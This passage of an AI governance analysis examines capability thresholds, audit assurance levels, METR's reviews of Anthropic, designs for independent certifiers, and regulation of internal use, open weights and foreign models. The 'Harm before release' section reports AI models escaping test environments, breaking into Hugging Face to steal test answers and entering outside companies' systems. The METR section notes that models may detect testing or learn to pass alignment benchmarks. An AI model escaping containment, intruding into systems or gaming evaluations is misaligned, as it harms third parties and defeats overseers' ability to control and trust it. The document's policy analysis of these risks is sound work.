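Benchmarks also saturate quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they would revise the tests and thresholds every six months. They thought HumanEval might already have been saturated by May 2025, but the study, published several months later, still included it in its formula. If each revision needed a delegated act, with its three to six months for objections, one revision might barely take effect before the next was due. The Commission could revise a list in its guidelines faster, though guidelines don't bind the courts.

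When every leading model passes a test for a dangerous ability, the test can no longer rank them, but it can still show that they all have the ability. This saturation is therefore less damaging to a legal threshold than to a ranking. The regulator needs a harder test only if it wants to know how far the models exceed the threshold.

### How many flagged models are over the line

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when few models exceed the legal threshold. Suppose a regulator tests 200 models, 10 of which exceed it. A test that catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 28 models, 19 of them wrongly.

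| | Over the line | Under the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 171 | 172 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 9 of the 28 flagged models, about a third, exceed the threshold. A law that banned every flagged model would stop 19 harmless models to stop 9 dangerous ones, and would still miss one dangerous model. These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for tests of hacking or biological weapons. They are probably not much better, because the results depend so much on tools and effort.

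Whether 19 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to a flagged model. Testing 28 models for another two weeks is a small burden when nine of them are dangerous. A second test with the same error rates would leave about ten models flagged, eight of them correctly, but would also wrongly clear one more dangerous model. This assumes the two tests fail for different reasons. If both teams gave Heron the same inadequate tools, the second test would add almost nothing.

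### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Capability thresholds already have some legal force in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, and then to follow what they published. Laws in New York and Illinois will require much the same from January. All three leave the threshold to the developer. Alder's framework could forbid launching a model that breaks into more than five of 20 practice networks, while a competitor's could allow 15. If the laws covered both companies, each would comply by keeping to its own limit.

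There are good reasons to let developers go first. They know their models best, and they can replace a saturated test in weeks. Bommasani and colleagues think these frameworks could lead the industry to agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, with outside auditing to keep competition fair.

So far the frameworks are a weak substitute for a legal threshold. Brundage and colleagues find that they often set a very high level for unacceptable risk, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for an outsider to verify. Companies also have an incentive to set lenient thresholds, since a company with a stricter threshold than its competitors delays only its own launches. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier AI policy in New York, which let companies decide whether a rule applied to them. Many concluded that it didn't. A large developer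 can't exempt itself from SB 53, but it can still decide that its model isn't dangerous.

The regulator could remove much of this problem by requiring every covered developer to report results on a few common tests, while leaving each company free to add its own.

### Regulating the company instead

A developer threshold requires no model testing, because the company's accounts show whether it applies. The better reason to regulate companies is the source of the risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the combination of a company's AI systems, computing hardware and decision-making, so evaluating one model in isolation can give a false picture of the whole. A model with excellent test results is still dangerous if thieves can copy its weights, or if nobody in the company has the authority to stop a launch. Duties on the company also carry over from one model to the next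 and can cover models it never releases.

A threshold based on company size can miss a small firm with a strong model. If Alder has 80 employees and $60 million in revenue, it is far below California's $500 million revenue limit, however good Heron is at hacking. DeepSeek is the usual real example, but Bommasani and colleagues note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look fairly small by conventional measures such as the number of employees. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, more firms of Alder's size will be able to build such models.

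Spending on AI research is a better measure than revenue because it rises before a laboratory has anything to sell, and it leaves out a supermarket chain with huge sales and a small AI team. A law could cover any company that exceeds either limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties would apply only to companies that exceed both.

A company's small size is a good reason to spare it some expense, since, as Brundage and colleagues accept, a start-up that can't afford even a basic audit might give up on a product. Size is a much weaker reason to excuse a company from finding out whether its model can do serious harm, because an attack hurts its victims just as much when the developer is small.

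### Compute or size first, then the test

Most of these weaknesses matter less if the law uses two kinds of threshold for different purposes. Compute or company size decides who must test, and the test result decides what else they must do. For Alder, with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the sequence could look like this:

1. In November, Alder notifies the regulator of the planned training run and secures its systems against theft.
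2. In April, it runs a prescribed set of tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, with prescribed tools and numbers of attempts.
3. If Heron is below the line on all of them, Alder files the results and can launch.
4. If Heron is over any line, outside testers repeat the work, and Alder has to show that its safeguards are adequate before it launches.

The early threshold also reduces false alarms. Suppose it cuts the 200 models to 30 and keeps all ten dangerous ones. The same test would then flag nine dangerous models and two harmless ones, so about four flags in five would be correct. That is the best case, because a real compute threshold would also exclude some dangerous models.

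The EU has only half of this design. A model is classed as having systemic risk based on compute, and its developer must then evaluate it, but the formal duties stay the same whatever the results. A developer with alarming results has more risk to mitigate, but under the Act it judges for itself how much mitigation is enough. For the United States, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the classified tests but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that officials would update over time. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without learning what the tests contain.

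Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could have several thresholds and cover any model that meets at least one. It would then cover a narrow model with one dangerous ability, even if the model's general scores were poor. They also suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions, which would help developers whose harmless models had been flagged by the test.

Models below the compute threshold remain the hardest case. A law could require any developer that discovers a dangerous ability to report it, whatever the model's size, but that gives a small company a reason not to look. Requiring a short test for models well below the main threshold would work better. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. Ten tests within those limits would cost at most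 $10,000 and take one person at most 30 days. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^24 FLOP should be able to manage that. Good tests for biological weapons cost far more, so a short test would have to rely on written questions and would miss some of what a laboratory study could find.

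## Independent certifiers: what they could check and who they would be

A law that requires outside testing of a model like Heron before launch must also specify what the testers certify. Nobody can currently establish that a frontier model is safe in general. A team could honestly certify something narrower, for example that in three weeks of trying it found no way to make Heron attack a certain kind of network. How much more a team can certify depends mostly on how much time it has and what the developer lets it see.

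### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. In January 2026, they estimated when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any concealment | Already |
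| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; checks on the chips themselves | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

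At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model on sale is the one it examined, so Alder could not submit a tamer version of Heron for the audit. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but only AAL-4 should withstand a rich company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms treaty. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that serious investment starts soon.

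An AAL-2 audit takes months, which is too long for a check that starts just before launch. If Alder hands over Heron on 1 June and plans to launch on 1 July, a certifier new to the company can reach AAL-1 at best. A certifier could reach a higher level only if it had already been working inside Alder for some time.

An auditor that examines only the public version of Heron could miss a version Alder's engineers use, which has fewer filters and wider permissions. Its findings can also go out of date, for instance if Alder connects Heron to a new tool in August. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. Under that rule, Heron's certificate would be invalid from August until someone had checked the new tool.

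### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's early reviews among the first AAL-1 audits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument's eight claims vary in strength. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent catastrophic harm if they did.

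*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

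If a model is safe mainly because it is too weak to do much harm, its weakness would be a shaky basis for a certificate, because the same argument may fail for the next model.

Limited access was part of the difficulty, because reviewers who see only a company's own account can't find what the company overlooked. More access would not solve all of it. In March, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests for an earlier model were sensitive enough, because models may notice they are being tested. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August report. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that training may teach models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra thinks the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.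 This objection matters less for audits of a company's procedures.

METR has since had much deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

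In November, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

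The October reviewers published without redactions but had seen little, while the November evaluators saw far more but left the public to take much of their reasoning on trust. Certifiers with deep access will usually face this trade-off between access and openness. One solution is for a government body to read the unredacted report. Any certification law should also give certifiers the right METR had to disclose that redactions were made and whether their findings depended on the redacted material.

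Ordinary checks before a release are much less thorough. For Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic did not submit to the British institute, METR (2026) ran a few tests during ten business days of API access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

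Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

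METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is some evidence against the charge of dependence. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish an unwelcome finding, but it cannot delay a model, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Deep access also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. A certifier that held several companies' weights would need security as good as theirs.

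### Three candidates

The job of certifying models could go to a government institute, to private bodies licensed by a government, or to a standards body funded by the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026.

| | Government institute | Licensed private body | Industry-funded standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical specialists in Britain; reportedly 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit | No body licensed yet | Not yet created |
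| Funding | Taxes | Fees from the developers it checks | Mostly industry |
| Access | By agreement in Britain and the US; by legal power in the EU | A legal right, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release |
| Conflict of interest | Pressure from politicians | Fear of losing a client | Funders all gain from easy tests |
| Liability | Usually hard to sue | Almost none under the FRONTIER Act | The proposal does not address it |

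A government institute can use classified information and doesn't need to please a client. But the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is short of money. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic (AAL-1) audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper (AAL-2) audit costs $1 million or more, so the center's entire budget would pay for 25 to 50 basic audits or at most 15 deeper ones.

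The EU's 36 people would be stretched in the same way. If developers released 30 frontier models a year and each review took a month, two or three reviews would be running at any time, with about 14 people on each. If each review took four months, as an AAL-2 audit easily could, ten would run at once with fewer than four people each. Both figures assume that all 36 people work on reviews, which would leave nobody to investigate incidents or read companies' reports.

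Sexton also worries that a White House with direct control over releases could use it for reasons other than safety. Private verifiers might keep politicians further from the decision, but Sexton accepts that they could become rubber stamps because the laboratories pay them. Sexton also accepts that they would find it harder to get classified information. Verifiers also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, many of whom have worked at the big developers or have friends there, so METR's social ties are probably typical.

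The industry-funded body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the body to have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board, and enough money to hire the best people and run large tests. The body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model and revise its evaluations perhaps every quarter. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test models for cyberattack risks, biological threats and signs of deception.

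Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also favour outside scrutiny before release and a body that can limit access to dangerous systems.

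Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the board decides, and developers provide most of its money, they could keep the scheme voluntary by never agreeing that the tests are ready. Congress could prevent this by setting a date or giving the decision to a federal agency. The laboratories would also help write the first tests, which is sensible because they know their models best, but it would give them influence over how their own models are judged. Hassabis expects the body to develop its own secret tests later.

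Liability deserves more attention than it gets in these proposals. American courts have generally protected FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work, so a similar AI body might ask for the same protection. Granting it would raise the same problem as the FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers.

### Aircraft, breast implants and factory pollution

US regulators have long let aircraft makers' employees do part of the certification work on the government's behalf. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in this role at Boeing said they had perceived "undue pressure". An international panel of aviation authorities found that the regulator knew too little about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.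 Boeing had made that software more powerful during development.

METR's team at Anthropic is different because Anthropic does not employ its members, though they depend on the company for information. The software change is the more useful parallel, because a certifier that approved Heron in June and never heard about the tool added in August would be in much the same position as the aviation regulator. A law should therefore require developers to report such changes and fine those that don't.

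The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants or inspect the business records that could have revealed the silicone purchases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Victims' lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland had different results in Germany and France. EU law now requires notified bodies to inspect makers of such devices without warning at least once every five years.

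The PIP case is a warning about audits that check procedures, because a company that sets out to cheat will have its paperwork in order. Auditors of AI companies would not regularly make surprise inspections until AAL-4, but these inspections require no new technology, so legislators could add them to a much more basic audit.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and have others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant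 met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved alone. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring a model's ability to help make a pathogen, and repeat measurements keep auditors honest only if the second team can get a reliable result. Still, the design would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign each of them a certifier and have a second team repeat a few tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, each developer hires and pays its own verifier. The common fund in Hassabis's proposal would at least stop a single developer from threatening to switch certifiers, though the industry could still press together for easier tests.

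Brundage and colleagues say that at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor. There is little reason not to require this at lower levels too. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Whether to make the check compulsory

Sexton argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them, and should do the same with the most powerful AI models, keeping any that fail off the market. The comparison with cars is mistaken, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but medicines and nuclear plants do need approval. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also compared AI to medicines before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, calling for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment.

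Their best argument is that voluntary testing fails when it matters most, because a developer can withdraw when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor. Sexton also points out that even the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

The usual objection is delay, because a frontier model may be obsolete before an FDA-style review ends. A fixed 30-day review would be much less disruptive, moving each launch back by a month without reducing the number of launches, provided the certifier has enough staff to review several models at once. If it doesn't, a queue will form, and the law will have to either allow release after 30 days anyway or let the delay grow. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so that they could use a new model to fix their software during the wait.

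A compulsory check would favour large companies. A $600,000 AAL-1 audit would cost Alder 1% of its $60 million annual revenue, but would cost a developer that earns $40 billion about 0.0015%. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models are below the frontier, but that does not help a small company with a model as capable as Heron. Charging developers in proportion to revenue would help more, and a common fund makes this easy.

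The danger of capture is harder to remove. Large developers have the money, the specialists and the best knowledge of the tests, so over time any certifier may come to see the risks as the developers do. But developers already have more influence under the present system, in which they write their own safety frameworks and choose their own evaluators. Assigning certifiers at random and repeating tests would reduce the danger of capture.

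The strongest objection is that certificates could give false assurance. Customers and courts may read a certificate as proof of safety when it records only that one team found nothing in three weeks. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that an earlier set of models posed little risk from automated research, but found the evidence for it inadequate. A certificate that recorded only the conclusion would have omitted this criticism, which was the more important part of the review.

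A compulsory rule should stop a release when testers find a listed ability without adequate safeguards, and otherwise let the model go ahead. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the ability is absent. If the law required a certifier to establish that a model was safe before release, an honest certifier would refuse every frontier model, and a less honest one would sign anyway. Under the recommended rule, if testers got Heron to break into a well-defended network on 20 June and then got past its safeguards, Alder could not launch it on 1 July. If they found nothing, Alder could launch Heron but could not advertise it as certified safe.

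## Internal use, open weights and foreign models

A rule that blocks Alder's launch on 1 July does not affect what Heron does inside the company in May. It comes too late for weights that Alder has already published. It may also fail to restrict a developer in another country whose model anyone can download.

### Harm before release

The best-known AI incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped a test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a software flaw unknown to its maker to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got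 into three outside organisations' systems during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing login details.

Companies can also use a model internally for months before launching it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes. A model used internally often has fewer safeguards and more permissions, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer could ask it to do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

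### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the AI Office's first formal requests for information. The office sent them to more than 30 developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

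OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the European Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models escaping control. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

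Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but Soares says it failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

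### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. The companies can argue that this exclusion applies because the models escaped during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market. He also said that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally does not cover models used only internally.

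The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code of Practice, under which a developer may continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

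The Commission's argument is fairly strong for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because the company is then clearly the model's provider and its duty to assess risk includes the development stage. The argument is much weaker for a research model that nobody outside the company will ever use, because the developer may never legally become its provider.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* identifies another way the Act could apply to internal use. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use in the Union. Heron would probably be covered, then, if Alder's engineers in Dublin used it as a coding assistant. The Act may apply less clearly to a closed test, even one in which Heron attacks a stranger's network, because a closed test is harder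 to describe as putting a system into service.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the Hugging Face test became real-world testing when the models reached the internet. That would stretch the definition, which describes a trial set up outside the laboratory to gather data and doesn't fit an accident well.

The companies might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption is probably narrow, because the preamble distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* compares the exemption with EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers build to study deception would qualify, but a model that helps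 develop the next product would not. A test environment that a model can leave is also a poor example of controlled conditions. But this is only an analogy, and EU data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include applied and privately funded work.

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest remedy may achieve little. It can have a model withdrawn from the market, but that would not affect a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also shut down one model and keep using another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem, which would address the cause more directly.

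### How other laws treat internal use

Several American texts mention internal use explicitly, so their coverage is less open to dispute than the EU's.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does about internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force; the Code is voluntary | Safety framework and incident reports across the model's life | Scope disputed; detailed Model Report due only at market launch |
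| California SB 53 | In force | Framework covers internal use; risk summaries normally every three months | Nobody verifies the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nearly the same, plus registration | The register lists developers, not their internal models |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Audits from 2028 check whether developers follow their frameworks | Main disclosures still depend on deployment |
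| Massachusetts Senate text | Bill | Outside evaluators test the most capable internal models | A bad result does not stop their use |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Framework covers the decision to use a model internally; the commerce secretary can suspend that use | Suspension requires an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Developers hand over code, data and weights on request | The ban on release applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |
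| China's Interim Measures | In force | Nothing | Unreleased models are exempt |

In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results.

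Internal use also tends to grow gradually. Suppose Alder assesses Heron in May, lets it edit the company's code in June, and lets it start training runs in July. Each step may look minor, and under the Code Alder largely decides whether its earlier safety case still holds. The Commission would learn from the EU's advance notification that Heron exists, but if Alder never sells the model, the Commission may never receive the detailed report on its abilities.

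An authority can demand information only if it knows whom to ask. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could request a model's weights, but officials might not know about a model that a company used only internally. Even when officials know who the developer is, they may have to rely on what it tells them. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

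A law could avoid the word "extensively" by listing the permissions that matter, such as internet access, the ability to change working software and the ability to start training runs. The developer would have to test the containment and tell the regulator before giving a covered model any of these permissions. This rule would be much easier to apply than one about when research becomes deployment. It still would not cover a model that escapes before it receives any permission, so the test environment also needs a security standard.

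### Why nobody can recall open weights

An open-weight model is a set of files, and each download is a complete working copy. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and 47 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. If Alder published such a model and the Commission demanded its withdrawal the next day, thousands of people could already have copies.

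A withdrawal would still do some good. Large hosting sites would probably remove the files, and law-abiding companies would stop building on the model. But the people most likely to misuse it would have no reason to delete their copies. They could run the model offline, where the developer can't see what they ask or cut off their access. They could also train it further to remove its safeguards.

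The check therefore has to finish before the weights are published, and the testers should try the model with its safeguards removed. A good result from Heron's public chat service would be weak evidence about a downloadable Heron. Alder could sell access for two months first, so that outsiders find some of the problems while it can still switch the model off, and then decide separately whether to release the weights. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives partly reflects this difference, because it lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report. But the developer could publish that report on the same day as the weights.

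The EU's exemption for open-source models depends on compute. Below the threshold for systemic risk, a developer whose model is freely usable, with public weights and architecture, does not have to provide technical documentation or information for downstream companies. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If such a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds another 1.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold. The developer then loses the exemption and must also meet the duties for systemic risk.

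### Whether open developers should face a stricter check

Certification would cost open developers more relative to their income. A university or small company that gives its model away has no sales to pay for a $300,000 audit. It also can't promise to monitor its users or correct every modified copy, so conditions written for chat services would amount to a ban. Openness also has safety benefits. Independent researchers can examine the weights without a company's permission, and defenders can use the models, as Hugging Face did after the July breach.

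The case for a stricter check on open-weight models is that their developers cannot recall the weights after release. If a closed model turns out to help with pathogens, its developer can quickly add a filter, but the developer of an open model cannot add one to copies that others have already downloaded. The cost of a stricter check is a good reason to fund it publicly, but it does not reduce the danger of releasing a harmful model.

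*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the relevant risk is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. This would be a good filter for deciding which open models need full testing before release. If ten downloadable models already have the same hacking ability, stopping an eleventh achieves little. If Heron would be the first with that ability, testers should examine it before Alder publishes the weights. Most open developers would then need at most a short comparison test.

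### Reaching a developer abroad

Most of these laws, including the AI Act, apply to foreign developers by regulating access to the local market. Under the AI Act, publishing a model in a public repository can count as supplying it in the EU, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's examples. A Chinese developer that uploads a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. Regulating market access works well when the developer wants European customers, but a developer that earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and a fine is hard to collect from a company without assets there.

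A foreign developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe. Weil advises American companies that want to stay outside the Act to prohibit EU use in their contracts, and Meta did something similar in 2024 in the licence for its downloadable image-reading models. People in the EU can still download a model despite such a licence. The Commission's guidelines partly deal with this by treating a European company that builds such a model into its product as the model's provider. But that company may know little about how the model was trained, and the rule doesn't cover someone who runs the model at home.

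An authorised representative gives officials a local contact. Foreign developers of models with systemic risk must appoint one in the EU, even if the models are open-source, and South Korea requires companies above certain sizes to appoint one. The representative can help an investigation by holding documents and answering questions, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights.

The United States can use export controls to restrict what its own developers send abroad and to limit foreign developers' access to advanced chips, but these controls do not stop an American from downloading a Chinese model. They also generally do not cover published software and technology, so they are most useful before an American developer publishes its weights.

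American officials have other powers over imported technology. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software or supplying updates to Americans. That ban was effective because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working without them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could extend to modified copies and models trained on the original model's outputs, but officials would still have to find the people running them.

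How much this matters depends on how far foreign open models trail the leaders. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in December 2026 they are some months behind the best closed American ones. In January, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. If that average also held for hacking, and an American rule kept a dangerous model from the public in July, hospitals and power companies would have until about the following February to prepare for a similar Chinese model that anyone could download. The delay for a specific ability could be shorter or longer, because the estimate measures general capability.

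Seven months is enough time to fix a lot of software but probably too little to prepare for a new pathogen. For dangers that take longer to address, a national release limit needs the cooperation of the countries where other developers work. China's filing rules apply to services offered to its own public, so they may not require a test before a Chinese company publishes weights for users abroad. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections and is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.
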